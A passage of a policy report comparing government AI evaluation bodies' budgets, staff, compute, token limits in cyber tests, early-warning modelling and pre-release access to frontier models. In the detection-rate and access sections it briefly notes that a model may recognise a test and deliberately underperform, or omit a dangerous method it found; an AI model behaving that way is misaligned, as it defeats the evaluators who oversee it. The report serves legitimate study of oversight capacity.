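| European Union | €46.5m to start the whole AI Office, 2024 | Not confirmed | Set-up money, upper limit | Low |
| Japan | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None | None |
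| South Korea | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None | None |
| Singapore | S$50m for the Digital Trust Centre, 2022 | Not confirmed | Set-up money, upper limit | Low |
| India | ₹205m over five years for "safe and trusted AI" | ₹41m | Average allocation, upper limit | Low |
| Canada | C$50m over five years from 2024 | C$10m | Average allocation | Low |
| United Arab Emirates | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None | None |
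| China | No single body to count | Not confirmed | None | None |

The UK's £60 million figure gets only a medium grade because DSIT published it more than a year before the reference date, but it is still much better documented than the others. The UK seems to spend far more than Canada or India, since the gaps are too large for a change in the counting rules to close. The table doesn't support a full ranking or show whether the UK still outspends the United States.

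### Bodies without a budget line

Some bodies, such as South Korea's and the EU's, are part of a larger organisation. When that organisation doesn't publish a separate budget for the body, an analyst can estimate a range. The smallest published total that includes the body gives an upper limit. Any government money set aside for the body alone gives a starting point for the lower end. Multiplying the number of technical staff by a plausible cost per person gives a figure in between.

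We can test this method on AISI, since its allocation for 2025/26 is known. The budget heading that covered AI came to £347 million, about five times AISI's £66 million allocation. An estimate based on staff numbers is too low. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, and if each cost £150,000 to £250,000 a year with overheads, a hundred would cost £15 million to £25 million, well under half of the allocation. The rest has to cover computing, grants, other staff and any technical staff beyond the first hundred.

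For a body with 30 technical staff and no published budget, the low cost of £150,000 per person gives an estimated budget of £4.5 million. Dividing AISI's whole allocation by 100 staff gives a high cost of £660,000 per person, which raises the estimate to about £20 million. The high estimate is more than four times the low one, so an analyst should publish both and avoid using the midpoint in a ranking. Even this range assumes that the body splits its spending in roughly the same way as AISI.

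### What budgets miss

Budgets are useful as an indicator because governments publish them in a similar form, legislatures vote on them, and outsiders can check them. But they leave out much of what an evaluation body uses. If a university or an intelligence agency lends the body an engineer and keeps paying the salary, the body's budget doesn't change. Secret work doesn't appear in the budget either.

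An evaluation body's budget can leave out a large computing cost. AISI's £66 million budget does not include the public computers it can use, which cost more than £1.5 billion. An institute in another country that rented the same computing time from a private company would seem better funded, even if it could run no more tests.

Budgets also leave out free use of commercial models. In the October package, OpenAI and Anthropic offered the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in model credits, while the government is providing £100 million. These credits are not for AISI, but they show how large such help can be. Their value is uncertain because the companies set the price of their own credits and "up to" guarantees no minimum. If a testing body depended on credits from the companies it tests, those companies could reduce its capacity without any change in its budget. A comparison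 should therefore list such help in a separate column from cash, with the donor's name.

Reuters reports that Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year. AISI's planned £60 million would cover about two and a half days of that. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so AISI doesn't need to match this spending, but a developer with that much money could easily outbid it for engineers.

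A larger budget does not give an evaluation body access to models. A body with a quarter of AISI's budget and a legal right to test could examine models that AISI can test only if the developer agrees.

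## Technical staff and computing power for testing

An evaluation body needs people to design its tests and computing power to run them. AISI advertises more than 100 technical staff, but the published EU figure includes lawyers and economists, and the US figure still needs confirming. Computing power is even harder to compare, because a government can own a large computer but give its testers little time on it.

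### Counting technical staff

Technical staff are the people who design, run or analyse model tests. Bodies draw that line in different places, so a comparison needs one rule for all of them:

- A person counts as technical if at least half of their job is work on tests, which includes maintaining the testing software. Policy, communications and grants staff don't count.
- Counts are in full-time equivalents (FTE), so someone who works two days a week adds 0.4.
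- Secondees (people on loan from another organisation) and visiting researchers count where they work, whoever pays them. They also go in a separate column, because the lender can take them back.
- Contractors count if they work under the body's direction. A company that delivers a finished test doesn't add to the staff.
- Vacancies don't count, but the number of unfilled posts is worth listing next to the total.

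Suppose a body's website lists 40people: 22 full-time testers, four half-time testers, three full-time secondees from a cyber agency, two full-time contractors and nine policy staff. The body also has six vacancies. It has 29 full-time-equivalent technical staff, 24 of them its own employees, but it could truthfully announce 46 posts.

AISI's technical team has roughly tripled in two years, from just over 30 researchers in May 2024. The current figure is a minimum, but it may include people who don't test models, since AISI also researches alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and how society can adapt to AI.

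*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a goal of 140 full-time equivalents (FTE). They work in six units, including one called "AI for Societal Good", so 125 is an upper limit on the number of technical staff. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 FTE.

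Gardhouse and colleagues think the AI Office is probably understaffed. They note that METR, a private non-profit evaluator, has 30 employees who study almost nothing but the risks of AI agents. The comparison is rough because the office can rely partly on developers' own tests. Under the code of practice, developers of the most capable models send the office a report on their evaluations.

In the United States, NIST put CAISI's budget at $11 million in 2026 and planned to raise it to $28 million in fiscal 2027. This gives a rough limit on staff numbers. At the staff costs assumed earlier for AISI (£150,000 to £250,000 per person), $11 million would pay for 33 to 55 people if CAISI bought nothing else. The team could be larger, because NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest-researcher arrangements as well as federal jobs, and another employer may pay a guest's salary.

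### Biology, chemistry and cyber skills

A head count of testing staff leaves out their specialties, which matter because a microbiologist and a hacker can't do each other's jobs. Cyber tests are often easy to score, since a program can check whether the AI agent broke into the target. In biology and chemistry, a specialist usually has to write the questions and judge whether an answer would help someone build a weapon or only repeats textbook material.

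A comparison should list full-time-equivalent technical staff by field, because two bodies with the same total can have different testing capacity. For example, one body with 20 technical staff might have 18 cyber specialists, one biologist and one chemist, while another has eight cyber specialists, six biologists and six chemists. The first can probably run cyber tests on several new models at once, but its biology testing stops when its biologist goes on leave. Where a body publishes no breakdown, the comparison should use job adverts and team names.

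AISI's blog gives some clues to its staff's mix of skills. Two posts from 2026 are labelled "Chem-Bio", while at least ten are about cyber security. This is weak evidence about staffing, because a government has good reasons to keep biological results secret.

A government testing body can also buy expertise. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI made to help government agencies judge the risk from a model. CAISSI can now test models on more chemistry without hiring another chemist, but someone in government still has to work out whether a high score matters.

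IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that a lack of experts already leaves US policymakers' questions unanswered. One example it gives is whether AI systems in the government's classified networks have vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. To answer that, a testing body would need cyber specialists with security clearances, and a head count wouldn't show whether it has them.

### Pay and turnover

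Pay is a useful supporting indicator because it affects whom a body can hire and keep. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base pay for technical roles. The last column below shows the midpoint of each range divided by the midpoint of the companies' range.

| Employer | Base pay, technical roles | Share of company pay |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office (senior roles) | $52,000 to $109,000 | 24% |
| UK AISI (senior roles) | $126,000 to $175,000 | 45% |
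| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 | 81% |
| Leading AI companies, European offices (senior roles) | $241,000 to $422,000 | 100% |

The lowest UK salary in the table is higher than the highest EU one. The UK also pays technical staff far more than policy staff, who get $49,000 to $74,000. But the EU range is the same for technical, policy and legal roles. The EU's problem may therefore be less the overall level of pay than Commission grades that don't allow extra pay for scarce skills. Slow recruitment and pressure to balance nationalities also make hiring harder.

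These figures are approximate. Gardhouse and colleagues took the government figures from official pay scales and job adverts, but the company figures come from Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay. The figures also cover only base pay, so they don't account for company shares, which would widen the gap, or for EU officials' allowances and lower taxes, which would narrow it.

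Turnover is the number of people who leave in a year divided by the average number of staff. No member's rate is confirmed, so the evidence is mostly about senior leaders. The US government hired a director for CAISI in April and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

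The three senior officials due to move to the White House would make up 5% to 9% of a staff of 33 to 55, but under 3% of a staff the size of AISI's. Reuters relayed that they would work under two White House officials who had already been helping to manage CAISSI for about six months. If the three keep working on tests, the US will lose little testing capacity even though CAISSI's staff will shrink. AISI has also had an interim director, with no sign that this slowed its testing. Departures of testers would be better evidence of lost capacity, and ABC News mentions departures from CAISSI but doesn't say how many.

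### Two kinds of computing power

Evaluators need to own or rent machines to run open-weight models. They can also retrain such a model to see whether its protections survive. AISI tested this on protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. It found that this protection worked but further training could undo it. The natural unit for measuring computing power for testing is chip-hours, the number of AI chips multiplied by the hours the testers can use them.

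Closed models normally run on the developer's computers, so evaluators pay for usage or receive free credits. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. A country with a huge supercomputer but no budget for tokens could test open-weight models thoroughly but could barely test closed ones. A comparison should therefore record yearly spending on tokens and the number bought.

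AISI has priority access to the UK's public computers but doesn't say how many chip-hours its researchers get. If the Japanese institute had 1% of the time on ABCI 3.0, which has 6,128 chips, it would have the equivalent of about 61 chips running all year.

The EU also has public supercomputers, but Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how the AI Office would get computing power for its evaluations. They warn that commercial cloud services could be a problem for tests that involve sensitive data or attempts to make a powerful model misbehave.

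"Not confirmed" has the same meaning here as in the budget table.

| Member | Technical staff | Machines for open-weight models | Paid usage of closed models | Confidence in staff figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | More than 100 | Priority access to public supercomputers, hours not confirmed | Not confirmed | High |
| United States | Not confirmed; budget would cover 33 to 55 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Low |
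| European Union | At most 125 in late 2025 | No clear plan | Not confirmed | Medium |
| Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Canada, UAE | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None |
| China | No single body to count | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None |

### How spending per test changes the result

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent can use on a task. An agent that reaches the limit fails, even if it was close to a solution. In 2026 AISI published several studies showing that these limits can make models look much less capable than they are.

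*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March, describes tests that AISI carried out with the security company Irregular. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. When an agent's history grew too long, software shortened it so the agent could continue.

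Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The newer models made better use of the extra tokens. AISI cautioned that the samples were too small for precise success rates and that it couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it.

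*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is the fuller version of this work. Its cyber data cover 71 tasks and ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, with five runs per task. In each task, the agent had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. It was told whether each answer was correct and could try again until it reached 50 million tokens.

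The researchers recorded how many tokens each successful run used. A run that succeeded after 12 million tokens counts as a failure under any lower limit. One set of long runs therefore gives an estimated score for every limit below the one used in those runs, assuming the agent would have worked the same way under a tighter limit.

All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, though the threshold was low. A model counted as still improving if its success rate rose by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling. With 355 runs per model, two extra successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens were enough. The result shows that success rates hadn't levelled off, but some models may have been making only small gains.

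AISI also has a longer test called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. McFadyen and colleagues gave five models up to 100 million tokens each, and three were still improving at the limit. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the attack with a limit below 30 million tokens.

Outside cyber security, the effect varied widely. The next table shows the average gain across six models when McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit above its usual level.

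| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
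| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The software gains are small partly because evaluators already use high token limits for those tasks. When it measures from 1 million tokens instead, AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. HealthBench is the clearest case where more tokens hardly helped, perhaps because the models had no way to check their answers. METR (2026) reasonably concludes from this kind of pattern that a single score is fine where extra spending barely changes it, but that elsewhere the measure must account for spending.

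A model's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, its estimate of this horizon for the best models rose from about two hours to about 14. The horizon also grew about 60% faster over the past year when measured at the higher limit.

There is some reason to doubt the exact figure of 14 hours. In May 2026 the longest task in AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks took a person 12 hours, so unless AISI has added longer ones, the estimate exceeds the length of any task it tested. AISI had also found that two recent models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved the longest tasks nearly every time with only 2.5 million tokens. That is hard to reconcile with a two-hour horizon, unless the two hours describe the general trend, which both models had beaten. The evidence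 supports the direction of the effect well but may not support a sevenfold increase.

Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that tasks which take people longer also take agents more tokens. A one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A low token limit therefore mostly makes agents fail the longest tasks they could otherwise complete, and those are often the tasks that matter most for safety.

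### What a test campaign costs

The cost of a testing campaign is the number of tasks multiplied by the number of runs per task and the cost per run. In AISI's March study, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, 71 tasks with five runs each would cost about $3,550 for one model, which even a small institute could afford.

Costs rise when a body tests many models in several ways. Suppose it runs 100 tasks five times each on 20 models a year, in each of three setups, such as with safeguards on, with safeguards off, and with different agent software. It would need 30,000 runs a year.

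In the next table, the success rates at limits of 2 million and 50 million tokens come from AISI's example of how a model's score could change. The two rates in between assume that the score rises by the same amount each time the limit doubles. The costs assume that spending falls in proportion to the limit, which exaggerates the savings, since runs that finish before reaching the lower limit cost the same under either one.

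| Limit per run | Cost per run | Cost for one model, one setup | Cost for the year | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million tokens | $10 | $5,000 | $300,000 | 30% |
| 10 million | $2 | $1,000 | $60,000 | 17% |
| 5 million | $1 | $500 | $30,000 | 12% |
| 2 million | $0.40 | $200 | $12,000 | 5% |

If the government wants a warning when a model's success rate passes 25%, a testing body with $30,000 for the year could run every test at 5 million tokens, find a rate of 12% and report that the model is well below the threshold. With ten times the money, it would have reported 30% for the same model. Ministers reading the first report could not know this unless it stated the token limit.

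A better way for the body to save money would be to run each task once instead of five times, which would cut the yearly cost at 50 million tokens to $60,000. The average score would become less certain, with a standard error of up to five points, but it wouldn't be systematically too low. The main drawback is that the body would miss more rare successes. If a model solves a task in 20% of its runs, five runs have a 67% chance of including at least one success, while a single run has only a 20% chance. Another better option would be to test fewer models, but test them properly.

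Testers can also save computing power by stopping once further runs would hardly change the estimate. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces free software that does this for a single task or a whole group of tasks. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind it, tested the method on evaluations with 200 questions and ten runs of each. The method removed 57% to 97% of the 2,000 planned runs without changing the overall conclusions. Those tests used public benchmarks such as maths questions, and the savings may be smaller for long cyber tasks with only five runs each. The software also requires more data when a model almost never succeeds, because a single success could be the finding that matters.

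At $300,000 a year, the full campaign would use less than half a per cent of AISI's budget, but almost a third of the budget of an institute with $1 million. For now, AISI is probably limited more by a shortage of people who can write good tests than by the price of tokens. That could change as tasks get longer. AISI cites a software test on which one recent model used up to a billion tokens. At the same price per token, 30,000 such runs would cost $6 million, more than half of CAISSI's $11 million.

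### Testing effort and early warning

More testing should reveal a dangerous capability sooner, but how much sooner? Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model to study this. It rests on several assumptions:

- Danger lies on a single scale, and evaluators can put their tests in order by the level of danger each one detects.
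- At each level, the tests have a detection rate, which is higher when the tests there are better or more numerous.
- Evaluators take the highest level that any test detects as their estimate of how dangerous the AI system is.
- There are no false alarms, so a test never shows more danger than the system really has.

Suppose the detection rate is a constant *k* at every level. Once AI systems are *d* levels past a danger threshold, the chance that testing has not yet detected this is e^(−*kd*). The estimated danger level is also about 1/*k* levels too low on average, so weak testing makes systems look safer than they are.

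In their main example, Bova and colleagues measure danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and assume it rises by one level per time step. They compare two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. The stronger set detects the crossing after 0.5 steps on average and the weaker one after 1.5. The weaker set also has a just under 10% chance of never detecting it.

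Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these results. They give the stronger tests an 86% chance of detecting the danger within one step of the crossing, and the weaker tests a 39% chance. If the detection rate rises in proportion to resources, as Bova and colleagues suggest for simplicity, quadrupling resources cuts the delay to a third.

Detection gets worse if evaluators lack the resources to develop hard tests. In a second example, both detection rates fall to 0.1 above level 6. The stronger set then misses the crossing about 10% of the time and the weaker set 40% of the time. The weaker set's average delay falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, but only because the average leaves out the cases in which it never detects the crossing. An analyst who looked only at delays would wrongly conclude that the weaker tests had improved.

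Low token limits can cause the same problem. A body with excellent hard tests may still have a low detection rate at the top of the scale because its agents run out of tokens on the longest tasks. In a comparison of countries, the token limit a body uses for its hardest tests may therefore be as informative as its number of tests.

Concentrating on hard tests doesn't solve this either. When Bova and colleagues moved most of the testing above level 6, evaluators learned little about the rise towards the threshold and noticed the crossing about one step later. They recommend balancing tests near the current level of danger with tests well above it. They also find that a government that starts late has to spend more in less time to get even a moderate chance of early detection, partly because it has no earlier results to show how fast danger is rising.

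The numbers in these examples are invented, and a time step measures AI progress rather than months. Bova and colleagues looked at real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another private evaluator, and concluded that they couldn't convert the results into detection rates. Real dangers don't lie on one scale, and a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly on it. The mathematics supports the claim that doing little testing at the top of the scale is risky, but a government can't use it to work out how many more months of warning another 20 testers would provide.

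## Access to models before release

Neither AISI nor the US testing centre at NIST can make a developer hand over an unreleased model, so what they can test depends partly on what developers agree to share. Counting signed agreements is the easiest way to measure this access, but not a very informative one. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model that AISI had not been able to test first, although AISI had as many partnerships that month as in August.

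The US has testing agreements with five developers, but NIST hasn't said how many days of testing they allow. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. Some were of models that were still unreleased, but NIST didn't say how many.

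### A scale for access

The scale below grades access on five separate questions.

| Grade | Leading developers that give access | Time before release | Depth | Publication | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | The public version | Nothing | No arrangement |
| 1 | One | 1 to 9 working days | Weaker safeguards or visible reasoning | Developer can edit the text | Goodwill |
| 2 | Two | 10 to 19 working days | Weaker safeguards and visible reasoning | Developer can remove only secrets | Contract |
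| 3 | Three | 20 working days or more | The weights | The body decides | Law |

The clear leaders among developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. An analyst should review that list every year. Access under a memorandum counts as goodwill if the developer can drop the memorandum without penalty.

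Depth of access matters because safeguards can hide what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model in two configurations. Fable is open to the public and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cyber security, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. An evaluation body with access only to Fable could test the safeguards well but would struggle to find out what an attacker could do after getting past them.

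Visible reasoning is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Testers who read it may find that the model identified the task as a possible test, or that it found a dangerous method and left it out of the answer. The weights are the numbers that make up the model, and an organisation that has them can retrain the model and run it on its own machines.

METR publishes its terms in enough detail to show how the grading works. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access for 10 business days to a version with visible reasoning. This access scores 2 for time and, because Mythos has the looser safeguards, 2 for depth. Publication scores 1 because Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an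 employee, and supplemented it with its own tests. A comparison should therefore also note which documents and staff a body can consult.

The five grades should stay separate. Adding them up would let a strong legal power make up for having no time to test, when a body needs both. For the same reason, the report should record what a body has a right to examine next to what it has examined. RUSI, a London defence think tank, warns in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that focusing on access to closed models can draw attention away from human capacity and infrastructure. A body with a grade of 3 but only five testers may be able to do little with its access.

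### The American arrangements

The US centre has the widest documented access in the comparison set. Its agreements cover all three leading developers, and NIST says that developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with evaluators from other parts of government. The notice period and publication terms are not public. A spokesperson told Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements are memoranda of understanding, which often aren't enforceable, so their basis could be scored 1 or 2.

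President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added a second route for the government to access models before release. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

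The 30-day review period is a maximum, so a developer that offers two days is still within the framework. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, and Axios reported on 8 July that the government had approved a broad launch. If the public got a model 12 days after partners did, a full 30-day review would have to start 42 days before the public release.

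The order gives this access to the federal government as a whole. The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber agency CISA lead the work, while NIST's director is only consulted. The counting rules exclude intelligence agencies, so the 30 days should go in a note beside the US centre's grades unless the centre's own testers turn out to get the models. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the framework may not help with biological or chemical testing.

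Outsiders can't check how the White House framework for testing AI models works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised it in August but had not published it by 10 September. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) relayed an Axios report that the reviews apply only to closed models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists among the unknowns whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

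It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. The order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, but ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic withdrew them. OpenAI then limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "not our preferred long term model" in a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By July the companies also needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners, according to CNBC's sources, cited in Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), although the White House called participation voluntary.

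The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and expects the government to retaliate against companies that refuse tests. The progressive Center for American Progress largely agrees, which makes the conclusion somewhat more credible given how different the two think tanks' politics are. The events of June show that the government was willing to control releases, but they are weaker evidence that it would punish a company for refusing tests. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's stated concern was that users could get past the models' safeguards. The legal analysis site Just Security argues that mandatory clearance would need a statute behind it, and the order doesn't invoke one. The US basis therefore stays at 1 or 2, with a note that developers may not feel free to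 refuse.

### The European Union's legal powers

The EU is the only member with a clear legal power over all three leading developers, but that power is poorly suited to testing before release. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, through the AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model. The Commission can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

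The office may evaluate a model only to check compliance when the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate EU-wide risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Act's duties apply mainly to models on the EU market, and it largely exempts earlier research and development. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for the strictest rules. The office may therefore learn of a model during training, but the notice doesn't give it a right to test the model. Under the code of practice, the developer's own safety report is normally due by the time of release.

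The Act's original timetable set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers. The Digital Omnibus amendments, in effect since July, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from the rules for general-purpose models. They also gave the AI Office more responsibility for products that a company builds on its own model. Neither change creates a general right to test models before release. An analyst should still check Article 92 in the consolidated text and record any completed evaluation separately from the power to carry one out.

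### How the UK lost access and got it back

AISI's access depends on developers' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that giving it a legal power to require access would take legislation. The voluntary arrangement worked well until September 2026. Anthropic, for instance, said in 2025 that it had given AISI several configurations of its models, including unprotected ones.

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos to AISI, although similar American organisations had received it. Jones reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. METR, a private organisation, thus had better access to the model than the British government. Asked about the omission, the Cabinet Office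 said only that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic. The same week, AISI tested OpenAI's new model, Astra.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. The official explained that "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

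The request may not have caused the September gap. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says it prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but the model came out more than three weeks before Politico's story. The White House may have made the request earlier, or Anthropic may have held the model back under limits it had already agreed with the government. AISI's test of Astra is also hard to reconcile with a policy covering every frontier model, unless US agencies had finished with Astra by then.

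It is also unclear how many models AISI missed. Two days before the Politico story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly treated these as the models affected, but neither company had confirmed this when he wrote. Mythos 5.1 is the only model that the reports agree was withheld.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Butcher adds that the reversal covered Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI has since tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so access has resumed in practice.

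Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was longer for Anthropic's models. The reported reversal came 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1, and AISI would normally have had the model some days before release.

### What the interruption means for scoring

| Date in 2026 | UK grade for developers | AISI's yearly budget | AISI's technical staff |
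|---|---|---|---|
| August | 3 | £60m | More than 100 |
| Early September | 2 | £60m | More than 100 |
| 24 September | 0 or 1 | £60m | More than 100 |
| After 11 October | 3 | £60m | More than 100 |

The grade for 24 September is uncertain because the reported request named only OpenAI and Anthropic, while the reversal also covered Google DeepMind. Whichever grade is right, the UK's access fell sharply while its budget and staff stayed the same. Grading access once a year, on 5 December, would give the UK a 3 and miss the episode.

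A better yearly measure is coverage, the share of leading developers' new models that a body tested before release. Suppose the three developers released 12 models in a year, and AISI certainly missed one and may have missed three others. Its coverage would be between 8 and 11 out of 12, or 67% to 92%. Publishing this range next to the latest grade would show that access has returned after a lapse. The longest interruption and its cause should have their own column, because missing one model through a scheduling problem is different from losing access to two developers at once.

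The practical loss in September may have been modest, because AISI could test the public versions after launch and US agencies were reviewing the models anyway. But AISI lost the chance to report a flaw before anyone could exploit it and, for Mythos, access to the version best suited to measuring dangerous capabilities.

### The comparison set

"Not confirmed" again means that the information may exist but still needs checking.

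| Member | Developers | Time | Depth | Publication | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3 | Not confirmed | At least 1 | Not confirmed | 1 | Medium |
| United States | 3 | Not published | At least 1 | Not published | 1 or 2 | High for developers, low for the rest |
| European Union | All three by law, use not confirmed | No general right before release | Decided case by case | Not confirmed | 3 | Medium |
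| Japan | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None |
| South Korea, Singapore, India, Canada, UAE | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None |
| China | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | 3, for domestic services | Low |

A signed agreement does not prove that an institute has access to models before release. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with the Japanese institute in October 2025, but cooperation on evaluation may be limited to work on methods or on released models. Joint tests by the international network may be limited in the same way. To fill these rows, an analyst could look for the names of outside testers in developers' system cards (the safety documents they publish with each model), and then ask each institute directly.

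China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, require companies to carry out a security assessment and register with the regulator before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. These checks are largely about prohibited content, and testing whether a chatbot avoids banned political topics doesn't measure whether it can help someone make a weapon.

### Access to a country's own models

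Access to the national model matters most when comparing testing capacity with spending on building models. A government that pays for a model can make testing a condition of the grant without passing a new law or asking the US government. The condition could require the builder to hand over the weights and a version without safeguards 20 working days before release, and to let the evaluation body publish its findings. Such a condition would score at least 2 on every question about the terms.

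It would also be cheap. At the prices used earlier for cyber tests, running 100 tasks five times each in three setups costs about $15,000 in paid usage per model. Staff time would cost more, but still very little compared with training a model.

No member is confirmed to have had its own evaluation body test a state-funded national model before release. The access described above for the UK and the US is to private companies' models, so it isn't evidence of such testing. The US centre may know a great deal about American AI but have no role in a model that another federal agency funds. The UAE's laboratory might examine a national model before a ministry deploys it, but that could be long after the model's release.

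Several national models have open weights, among them the UAE's Falcon and Singapore's SEA-LION. An evaluation body has the deepest possible access to these models once they are released, but may have no access before then. The timing matters more than for a closed model because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If a test finds a serious problem a week after release, the government can warn users and fix the next version, but the faulty model stays in circulation.

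Access to a national model can also involve a conflict of interest. In India, the IndiaAI Mission both supports the building of models and runs the safety institute. An official there could easily get the institute early access, but could also want a result that draws little attention. The entry for a national model should therefore state who decides whether to publish the findings.

### Goodwill or law

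Supporters of voluntary access argue that developers will share more with a partner than with a regulator. A law has to specify in advance what a company must provide, and lawyers may then advise the company to provide only that. Under voluntary arrangements, developers have handed over models without safeguards, and the terms can change as quickly as the models do. AISI's record of finding vulnerabilities before release supports this argument. The American record is harder to use as evidence, because developers there had seen how export controls could hurt a competitor and may have cooperated for that reason.

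Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue against relying on goodwill because AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted. The September episode supports this, since a request from another government was enough to cause it, without any falling-out between AISI and the developers.

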